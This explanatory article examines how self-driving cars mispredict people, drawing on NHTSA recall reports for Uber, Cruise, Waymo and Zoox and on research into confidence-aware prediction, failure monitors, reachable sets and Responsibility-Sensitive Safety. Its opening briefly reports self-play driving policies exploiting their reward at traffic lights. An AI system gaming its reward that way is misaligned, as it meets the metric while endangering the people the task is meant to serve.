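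Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of a real city. These policies did worse than Gigaflow's in the CARLA and Waymax simulators. They learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave them no incentive to stop at stop signs. Cars that all ignore stop signs may learn to avoid each other, but a human driver on the cross street expects them to stop.

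*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance kept improving with more self-play, and that the learned driving carried over to real-world sensor data after some adaptation. But a system that can handle real images may still be unable to handle real people's reactions.

Most tests of these policies use recorded or simulated traffic, and both still depend on a human behavior model. In a replay, the other drivers do what they did in the recording, whatever the tested car does. If the car merges into a gap, the replayed driver behind may run into it, although a real driver would have braked. Simulated drivers can react, but someone has to decide how, and a wrong choice can make a dangerous merge look safe.

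## What part has misprediction played in self-driving car incidents?

When a self-driving car crashes on a public road, its maker can look up what the software predicted, and some of those findings become public. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. The report describes the defect and the remedy, which for driverless cars is usually a software update. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, three companies that have run robotaxis, have all blamed a wrong prediction about another road user in their recall reports.

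The companies write these reports about their own products, and the reports cover only errors that led to trouble. The public rarely hears about wrong forecasts when the car has room to recover. The reports therefore show how mispredictions cause harm, but not how common mispredictions are.

Misprediction was a cause of an incident if the car would have driven safely with a correct forecast and nothing else changed. If it would still have done the wrong thing, the fault lay elsewhere, for example in what it recognized or in the rules it followed.

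### A bus that did not yield

On February 14, 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, tried to get around some sandbags in its lane. It let several vehicles pass and then moved back toward the center of the lane, in front of an approaching city bus. According to CBS News' *DMV*, Google said the car had predicted that the bus would yield. The bus kept going at about 15 miles per hour, and the car, moving at 2, hit its side. No one was injured.

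The car would have waited if it had correctly predicted what the bus would do. Its prediction that the bus would slow or stop was understandable, since the test driver, who had been watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. A model that perfectly imitated the test driver's judgment would therefore have made the same mistake. Inquirer Technology's *Google self-driving car collides with bus* quotes Google's guess that the bus driver assumed the car would stay put.

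Google changed its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than smaller ones. The change makes a similar crash less likely, but the car still has to judge whether the driver of a small vehicle will make room.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

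Insurance Journal's *Uber's Self-Driving Car That Killed Pedestrian Lacked Tech to Detect Jaywalkers* (2019) reports that radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she had not yet entered the car's lane. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. Streetsblog USA (2019) lists the labels as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The NTSB found that these changes prevented the system from correctly predicting her path.

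How a self-driving car classifies an object affects where it predicts the object will go, because road users move differently. A vehicle in the next lane will probably stay there, while a pedestrian may be crossing. When the car reclassifies an object, it can also stop using the record of the object's earlier movement, which is the best evidence that the object is crossing.

Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the NTSB also found that the design of Uber's system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Leaving out jaywalking is worse than underestimating how often it happens. In a probabilistic model, an omitted possibility has a probability of zero. New evidence updates a probability by multiplying it, so a zero stays at zero however far into the road the person has walked.

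The software did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, which KPBS (2019) reports was too late to brake safely. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 21 meters in 1.2 seconds, but it needs about 23 meters to stop even under hard braking. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 100 meters. A correct forecast at that point would probably have left enough time to stop.

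Misprediction was only one cause of the crash. The software also failed to recognize what its sensors detected, and an attentive operator might have prevented the crash. Tempe police concluded that the operator, whose job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* lists weak corporate governance and limited public oversight as further causes.

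### Vehicles that moved in unusual ways

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling. The car had seen both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. Then the rear section hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed the front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it. The car therefore began braking too late, although it could see the rear section slowing.

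In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which had no driver and was being towed. A tow truck in a central turn lane was pulling it backward and at an angle, and it stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo car touched the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup did not follow directly behind the tow truck.

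The second contact illustrates a risk of running one behavior model in a whole fleet. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas two human drivers who misjudged it would do so somewhat independently.

Both incidents were failures to predict motion, and a correct prediction would have prevented them. But they are weak evidence about predicting human choices, because the Cruise software was wrong about a hidden part of a bus and the Waymo software about how a towed vehicle moves.

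A Zoox crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 involved another driver's choice. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The robotaxi could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going. It then planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time when the vehicle stopped. The robotaxi was empty, and no one was injured.

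Predicting that another driver will get in the way, as the robotaxi mistakenly did here, doesn't always lead to the safest plan. For example, a car that predicts another vehicle will cross its lane may steer for the space that vehicle would leave behind. If the vehicle stops instead, it will still be in that space.

Zoox paused its driverless cars after the crash. Once simulations showed that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour, the company returned the cars to slower areas before fixing the software. Lower speeds gave the cars more time to recover from a bad prediction, and a car needs less than half as much distance to stop from 30 miles per hour as from 45.

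### Braking for a collision that was not coming

Excessive caution can also cause crashes. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within four days. In Las Vegas, one vehicle braked harder than necessary for a bicyclist beside it, just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the second vehicle and moved across to its other side. According to Zoox, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard.

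Only the San Francisco account clearly describes a wrong prediction. In Las Vegas, the software may have mispredicted what the bicyclist would do, or predicted it correctly and braked too hard for the risk. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes minor. It had already updated the software when it filed a recall in March 2025 in light of NHTSA's position. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred since April 28, 2024.

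When real threats are rare, even accurate software can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a car passes close to a cyclist 10,000 times, and only one of those cyclists is about to swerve into its path. If the software detects 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases, it will brake unnecessarily about 100 times and correctly about once. A planner that considers only the danger ahead will brake for all those false alarms. One that also predicts what the person behind the car will do might brake more gently.

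### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. The car turned left and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side of the bus.

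Waymo gave its explanation that December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles," which include public buses and school buses. On August 20, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

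Waymo does not explain exactly what the cars predicted. Presumably they sometimes predicted that a bus with its lights still flashing was about to pull away. With a correct prediction, the cars would have had no reason to move. But a stricter rule would also have kept them in place, since passing an extended stop arm is illegal whatever the car predicts the bus will do.

Waymo responded by changing the rule so that its software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but does not mention undoing the change to the prediction method. An advantage of changing the rule is that the car should stay put even if it mispredicts what the bus will do.

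The old feature had not caused this behavior with the old predictions. As with the pedestrian at the curb, a small difference in a forecast can reverse the car's decision. Suppose a car drives on to get out of the way when its model estimates more than a 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus. If the old model estimated 45% for a waiting school bus and the new one estimates 55%, the car goes from always waiting to always driving on. This could happen even if the new model were more accurate for traffic overall.

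Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On October 30, the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular software release. Waymo knew of no collisions connected with the behavior, but it knew of 12 traffic citations for events between September 25 and November 14. It argued that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, but accepted that passing might be riskier than staying still.

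### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, and said it believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. A week after the update, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, wrote to Waymo for NHTSA about 19 incidents the district had documented. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

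The district said that five of its incidents came in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates. These five are weak evidence that the updates didn't solve the problem, because Waymo was still installing them until November 17 and some cars may not have had them yet. CBT News reports an incident on December 1, which is stronger evidence because every affected car had the new software by then.

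In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the evidence needed to find the cause of each incident, including video, the path the car had planned, and the paths it had predicted for other road users. These records could show whether a car expected a stopped school bus to leave or failed to notice its signals. NHTSA also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of violations.

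At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as preliminary, and the probable cause was still under investigation. A better forecast of the bus's movements would not have corrected the worker's answer.

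On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to formally review whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's document, reports that NHTSA kept the total number confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

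The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the query. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year. Two thirds would then have come after the fix, although the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to fewer than 2. Even so, it would be hard to call the fix a success if 20 such incidents followed it, since each one could put a child in danger.

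The public evidence does not yet show whether the new rule failed. It did if the cars in the later incidents were still moving to get out of a bus's way. But if those incidents mostly resemble the one with the remote worker, the rule may have worked as intended while other faults remained.

### How the errors came to light

In all four recalls in the table, the company identified the error after something went wrong on a public road.

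| Recall | Affected software in use from | First known event | Update complete | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | January 12, 2023 | March 23, 2023 | March 25, 2023 | 300 | One collision |
| Waymo, towed pickup | March 17, 2022 | December 11, 2023 | January 12, 2024 | 444 | Two minor collisions, no injuries |
| Zoox, car leaving a driveway | August 1, 2024 | April 8, 2025 | April 17, 2025 | 270 | One collision, no injuries |
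| Waymo, school buses | August 20, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions |

Some errors took much longer to come to light than others. The error with school buses appeared within about a week of the software reaching most of the fleet, because cars meet school buses every school day. The error with the towed pickup went unnoticed for almost 21 months, because few vehicles travel backward and at an angle. Several months without an incident are therefore much better evidence about common situations than about rare ones.

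Companies can fix an error quickly once they know about it. Cruise updated its whole fleet two days after its crash, and no company could correct a bad habit shared by 300 human drivers that fast. But an update can spread a new error just as quickly, as the August 2025 release did.

### Failures with other causes

Many of the problems robotaxis have had on public roads did not involve predicting what people would do. In a recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo (2026) blamed software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. Waymo began installing an update on June 16, 2026, and started returning its cars to freeways on June 25.

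*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 later incidents with closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, but California's regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because workers were present in the construction zones. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide. A car would need to predict the workers' movements, but the mistake in these incidents was entering the closed lane.

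Another recall covered cars that slowed down for standing water on faster roads but still drove into it, which NHTSA (2026) warned could cause a loss of control. Even a perfect model of human behavior would not fix this problem, because it concerns how the cars respond to flooded roads.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It is unclear whether misprediction played a part. That depends on when the car could first have seen the child and what it predicted the child would do. A bad forecast is a more likely cause if the child was in plain view than if the child was hidden until the last moment, in which case the car may have needed to allow for people it could not see.

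### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

A list of failures is misleading without the distance driven. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million each week that fall. Rivers repeats Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that figure is right, the cars are unlikely to be regularly mispredicting people in dangerous ways.

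The figure comes from the company itself and depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Robotaxis work in selected areas, so a fair comparison needs people driving on similar roads in similar conditions. People leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, but they are also rarer, so chance affects the result more.

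As in the game studies, a clean record does not rule out rare failures. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 37% chance of driving that far without causing a death.

Crash rates also combine every cause, so they don't measure how much of the remaining risk comes from mispredicting people. They omit dangerous behavior that doesn't end in a crash, so the 12 school-bus citations would not have changed Waymo's crash rate. The rates also come from software that Waymo has since replaced. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles when it changed its prediction method in August 2025, almost none of them with the new method.

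## Can a planner notice that its model of a person is failing?

The robotaxi companies learned of their software's bad predictions only after something had gone wrong on the road. A planner could in principle detect such errors earlier, because it can soon check its predictions against what people do. If the predictions start to miss, it can allow for a wider range of behavior and leave more room.

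### Surprise as evidence against the model

Fisac and colleagues gave their drone, which uses the Boltzmann model, a way to notice when that model is failing. They treat the model's rationality coefficient, β, as the drone's confidence in the model, whereas researchers usually treat it as a fact about the person. Lowering β makes the drone rely less on its forecast, as it should when someone walks around a coffee spill that the model leaves out.

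The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten candidate values of β. After every movement it observes, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new P(β) = P(action | β) × old P(β) / Σ P(action | b) × old P(b)

The sum covers every candidate value b. A candidate gains probability if it made the observed action more likely than the other candidates did on average.

Suppose β can only be 0 or 3, and both values are equally likely at first. The person can head for the goal or turn away, and heading for the goal is worth 1 more to her. She heads for it with a probability of 50% if β is 0 and 95% if β is 3, so the drone's forecast is the average, 73%. Then she turns away. Turning away had a probability of 50% under β = 0 but only 5% under β = 3, so the probability of β = 0 rises from 50% to 91%. The predicted chance that she heads for the goal next falls to 54%. She would have to take four steps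 toward the goal to bring the probability of β = 0 back below 50%.

The drone also gives older observations less weight. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a version in which β has a small chance, ε, of being reset at each step. This matters after a long run of good predictions. Without the chance of a reset, ten steps toward the goal would lower the probability of β = 0 to 0.16%, and a sudden turn would then raise it only to 1.6%. With ε at 10%, the probability is at least 5% before each observation, and the same turn raises it to at least 36%.

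### How the drone performed

When the drone checks a planned path, it allows for the farthest it could drift off that path. But it applies its 1% limit on collision risk only to the riskiest single moment, not to the whole path. If a path had a 0.9% risk at each of five moments, its total risk could be as high as 4.5%, and the drone would still accept it. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to make up for it. In the journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (2019), Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues say that the paths meet the chosen risk limit only "to a good approximation".

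Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with two whose confidence was fixed, one very low (β = 0.05) and one high (β = 10). All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal in the model. When people walked around a spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive drone generally kept farther from them than the other two, and it reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept about the same distance, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

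Surprisingly, the drone with constant low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one. The 1% limit may be part of the reason. The test area was 3.66 meters square, and the drone had to stay out of a 0.3-meter square around the person. If that person were equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the chance of a collision at any one spot would be only 0.7%, before allowing for the drone's drift. A forecast can therefore become so spread out that no spot exceeds the limit.

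The method assumes that the person does not react to the drone, and the people in the replayed recordings could not react to it. If a real person stepped aside to let the drone pass, the method might count her movement as a failure of its model and make the drone more cautious. Bajcsy argues that leaving reactions out is reasonable because models of how people react are often wrong too, and the confidence estimate is meant to protect against such errors. The tests also involved only one person at a time, whose position a motion-capture system measured about 235 times a second. A drone outside the laboratory would have to use less precise sensors.

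### When the warning comes too late

Past prediction errors give a planner little warning when a wrong model fits a person's behavior until the last moment. A driver who plans to brake late for a merging car behaves, until he brakes, just like one who has not seen it. Nothing the second driver does contradicts a forecast that he will yield until he fails to brake, so the planner's confidence in that forecast may be highest just before it fails. Likewise, the pedestrian at the curb may do nothing surprising before stepping into the road.

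Bajcsy calculated how quickly a robot could learn that its model does not cover a person's behavior. In a simulated bookstore, the robot would need between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started, even if the person moved in the most revealing way. A car at 40 miles per hour would travel 16 to 49 meters in that time.

Regaining confidence can take longer. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, considered a robot that is 90% sure a person is moving at random when she is walking straight. The robot needs 3.2 to 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that she is walking straight. It takes longest if she keeps veering by 15 degrees, the least typical direction the model still treats as likely for someone walking straight. A cautious robot can plan for both possibilities until the longest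 time has passed. In an example in Bajcsy's thesis, a robot that committed to one possibility earlier, at a time chosen by rule of thumb, collided.

Bansal and colleagues also looked for forecasts that remain useful when the robot's initial beliefs are wrong. In their example, a robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but she walks straight between them. Each of her steps is fairly likely, but the whole path is unlikely because the probabilities multiply. If each step has a probability of 30%, five in a row have a probability of 0.24%, and a planner that ignores paths with a probability below 1% could ignore hers. In their simulation, a robot using an ordinary Bayesian forecast collided with the person.

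Their alternative uses probabilities only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. It then computes every position the person could reach through a series of likely actions. Each imagined step changes the robot's beliefs about her goal, which changes which actions count as likely next, so the method tracks both her position and those beliefs. With a cutoff of 20%, all five steps in the example above stay in the forecast. A robot using this method passed the person safely in simulation, and the researchers also demonstrated it with a real wheeled robot and a person.

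This forecast covers everywhere the person is likely to go as long as the robot counts all her likely actions as likely, which is easier than getting every probability right. But it still leaves out actions that are rare even for her, and it is too narrow if the cutoff is too high.

### Widening a forecast in time to stop

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the confidence estimate to a neural network that predicts how other drivers will steer and accelerate. When a driver does something the network gave a low probability, the method widens the predicted range of actions, by up to nearly six times in tests. It then calculates everywhere the driver could reach using actions in that range. This calculation is normally too slow to repeat while driving, so Nakamura and Bansal trained a second network in advance to approximate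 the answer for many ranges. Checking for a possible collision then took about 4 milliseconds.

They tested it on two simulated encounters, with the automated car approaching an intersection at 21 meters per second (47 miles per hour). In one, another driver made a U-turn from the far right lane. The car using the confidence estimate detected the danger 52.46 meters before the stop line and stopped in time without braking fully. The car without it needed about 22 meters to stop even at full braking, but detected the danger only 10.49 meters before the line and crashed.

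In the other encounter, a driver ran a stop sign while the cars around him stayed still. The network had predicted that he would stay still too. The first version of the car detected the danger at 47.8 meters and the second at 5.83 meters, and again only the first avoided a crash.

These distances show how much an extra two seconds can matter, but not how often the method would provide those seconds. Nakamura and Bansal chose both encounters because the network was likely to predict them badly, and they tuned the lowest confidence level by hand to make the car safe in both. They did not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

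The approach can also account for drivers who react to the car. Bajcsy's thesis describes a car that merges into a roundabout and estimates how much its own movements influence another driver. The car needs less space if the driver makes room as predicted, but otherwise it goes back to guarding against everything he could physically do. It can therefore benefit from cooperation without depending on it, provided it notices early enough when the driver isn't cooperating.

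Andreea Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used the same signal, which they called situational confidence, for a robot that learns from people's corrections. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and its model includes only two things people may care about, the cup's height and the length of its path. Someone pushes the arm sideways to keep the cup away from a laptop. If the robot had to explain the push using height and length, it could learn a preference the person doesn't have. Instead, when neither explains the push well, the robot's confidence falls and it learns little from the correction, though its model still leaves out the laptop.

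### Which prediction errors matter?

Many wrong predictions have no effect on a machine's plan, so a planner that became cautious after every one would often slow down unnecessarily. Developers usually measure a predictor by its average displacement error, the average distance between where it predicted people would be and where they went. This measure gives an error about a distant car the same weight as an equally large error about the car ahead. Nakamura and colleagues proposed instead measuring regret, which is how much worse the machine's plan was than the best plan it could have chosen had it known what people would do.

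The simplest version of regret subtracts the reward of the chosen plan from the reward of the best one. But the same difference can mean different things in different situations. The car that crashed because it expected a stopped truck to move had a regret of 11.4. Another car, which swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at an intersection, had a regret of 11.7, so the swerve scored as slightly worse than the crash.

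Nakamura and colleagues therefore turned rewards into probabilities, using the Boltzmann formula for the car's own plans instead of a person's actions:

regret = highest P(plan | what people did) − P(chosen plan | what people did)

The crash now scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. But the new measure gives too low a regret when several plans would have been equally good. If one plan would clearly have been best, its probability is close to 1, and failing to choose it gives a regret close to 1. If ten plans would have avoided a crash equally well, each has a probability of about 0.1, so the regret is only about 0.1, even though the crash was easier to avoid. The Boltzmann model has the same problem with near-identical routes.

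The researchers tested the measure on 96 simulated 20-second drives and selected the 20 with the highest regret. Only 35% of these were also among the 20 with the highest average displacement error. In one drive that only the displacement measure selected, most of the error came from repeatedly predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes. The two versions of regret agreed on 95% of their selections, so turning rewards into probabilities made little difference here. The probability version also works for planners that have no explicit reward.

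They then gave the predictor extra training on different sets of drives and tested it on three high-regret drives they had held back:

| Extra training | Average displacement error | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.8 |
| 20 drives with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.5 |
| 20 random drives | 0.366 | 7.2 |
| 20 drives with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.8 |
| All 76 available drives | 0.326 | 1.2 |

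Training on the high-regret drives instead of random ones reduced the displacement error by only 9%, but it reduced the collision cost by almost half. Training on all 76 drives hardly reduced the displacement error further, but it reduced the collision cost by another two thirds. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three test drives.

Regret can only be calculated afterwards, because it depends on what people did. The calculation also assumes that they would have done the same if the machine had chosen another plan, which may be wrong when people react to the machine. And regret can miss an error that happened to be harmless but could cause a collision another time. In a test with a real robot and a pedestrian, a wrong prediction that led to a collision scored 0.307, while one that didn't affect the robot's progress scored 0.053.

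### Detecting failures while driving

A car also needs a warning before it knows how an encounter will end. One approach is to watch for a change in the size of its recent prediction errors, but an error that is normal on a busy street may be worrying on a highway. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that errors switch between a low and a high range even in ordinary traffic. The high range accounted for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the roads and the predictor. A single alarm threshold would therefore be too sensitive in some places and too slow in others.

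The monitor estimates which range the car is in and adjusts its threshold to match. It keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. Suppose each unusually large error adds 2 to the total and each ordinary error subtracts 1, but the total can't fall below zero. If the threshold is 5, three large errors in a row set off the alarm, no matter how long the predictions had been good before that.

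The monitor took an average of 8.2 time steps to detect a change when the researchers specified in advance what the new errors would look like, and 12.4 when they did not. At two steps per second, a common rate for recorded traffic, 8.2 steps would take about 4 seconds.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a later version of the monitor that needs no description of the new errors. It compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs expected in normal operation, so it can also detect a change in how often errors move from one range to another. Raising the alarm threshold increases the guaranteed limit on detection delay proportionally, but increases the guaranteed average time between false alarms exponentially.

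With a threshold that caught 95% of the failures, the new monitor wrongly flagged 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in dense city traffic. The best alternative wrongly flagged 36% and 51%. These rates are too high for a car to brake hard at every alarm, especially since motorcyclists have already run into the back of robotaxis that braked unnecessarily. The car might instead widen its forecasts or slow down gently. Guo and Su also created the failures artificially, by shifting recorded positions by about half a meter on average.

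Monitors of this kind can't measure the full error in a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid this delay by testing the predictor on what has already happened. They train an additional network to predict the second half of a road user's recorded path from the first half. The warning score measures how strongly the prediction error would push the network to change its internal values. The size of the error itself was almost useless as a warning.

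The method scored recordings from unfamiliar cities and weather higher than familiar ones in 71% of comparisons, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. It did much better in simple simulated traffic. One second before a collision, it scored the dangerous drive higher than a safe one in about 96% of comparisons at intersections and roundabouts. But one second is too little time for a car at 40 miles per hour to stop, because it covers 18 meters in that second and needs about 23 to stop.

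The scores can also be lower for unfamiliar maneuvers than for familiar ones, when they should be higher. This often happened when De Vita and colleagues removed some maneuvers, such as left turns, from the training data. They suspect that removing so much data kept the predictor from training properly.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss many bad predictions. *DONUT* (2025), which presents a model that predicts the paths of road users, examines 100 scenes in which even the model's closest forecast ended more than 5 meters from the true position. Rare events, such as vehicles leaving the road or maneuvering illegally, occurred in 27% of them. The model predicted the wrong speed in 46% and missed a turn in 19%. Drivers change speed and turn all the time, so these scenes may contain nothing unfamiliar to detect.

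## What can be guaranteed by assuming the worst people could plausibly do?

A warning that a forecast is failing may come too late. Instead of relying on the forecast, a planner can work out everywhere a person could reach and avoid all of those places. This requires limits on how people can move but no probabilities, and the guarantee holds as long as people stay within those limits.

### Keeping clear of everywhere a person could go

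A reachable set contains all the positions a person or vehicle could reach within a given time under stated physical limits. For someone who can walk in any direction at up to 1.6 meters per second, the set is a circle with a radius of 1.6 meters after one second and 4.8 meters after three. Its area grows with the square of the time, from about 8 square meters to about 72.

The planner computes the set for each future moment and looks for a path that stays outside it. The robot only needs to be able to stop safely after its next short step, even if the rest of the path to the destination isn't clear, because it can then see where the person actually went and start again from a small circle.

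The set of actions people could plausibly take includes detours, panic and changes of mind that no designer thought to list. It would have included Elaine Herzberg's path across the road in Tempe, with or without a crosswalk, if the software had recognized that she could walk.

A worst-case forecast includes many things that people on an ordinary street almost never do. Someone standing 2 meters from a car's path could step into it within 1.25 seconds. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 22 meters in that time and needs about 23 to stop. At one point in its approach, the car can therefore neither stop before reaching the person nor be sure of getting past first, so a planner that assumes the worst would have to slow down for everyone standing that close to the road. Bansal and colleagues call such forecasts overly conservative and add that they typically don't use what the robot has observed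 about the person.

The circle is also too small for someone who runs. At 5 meters per second, a runner could be 15 meters away after three seconds, so the circle would need almost ten times the area. A designer who chooses the walking limit therefore leaves out some real behavior.

### A following distance that can be proved safe

On a highway, no car can guard against everything that other drivers could physically do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car with others on every side. No action it takes can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

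Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose an alternative called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. RSS turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into rules such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and being careful where visibility is limited.

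For one car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least it will then brake
- b_max, the most the front car is assumed to brake

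The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars are going 20 meters per second (45 miles per hour). The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe following distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 meters. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the last term falls to 20 and the distance rises to about 48 meters.

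The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions covers each period from one safe moment to the next. While the gap is longer than d, the cars can't be touching. When the gap shrinks to d, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees enough room for this. If the car stops, it may not start again until the gap is safe, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to confirm that cars obeying the following-distance rule don't collide, and converts the verified model into code that keeps the guarantee.

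Neither proof shows that real drivers stay within the limits. If the rear car keeps the 43-meter gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap could be 5 meters too short, and the rear car would hit the front car at about 6 meters per second (14 miles per hour). This would happen only if the rear car also accelerated for the full half second and then braked no harder than 4 m/s². If it braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with more than 20 meters to spare. The formula therefore leaves some margin, but only when the rear car does better than the proof requires, so the proof does not guarantee it.

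Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't know how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Assuming a higher braking limit covers more cases but makes the car more defensive. With no limit, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which requires a 68-meter gap in this example. They argue that regulators should choose the values, because the choice determines what every driver, human or machine, may assume about the others.

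Some of the rules also assume cooperation. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, the safe distance is the room they need to stop if both brake. With the same numbers, that is about 136 meters, which is not enough if one driver is asleep and doesn't brake.

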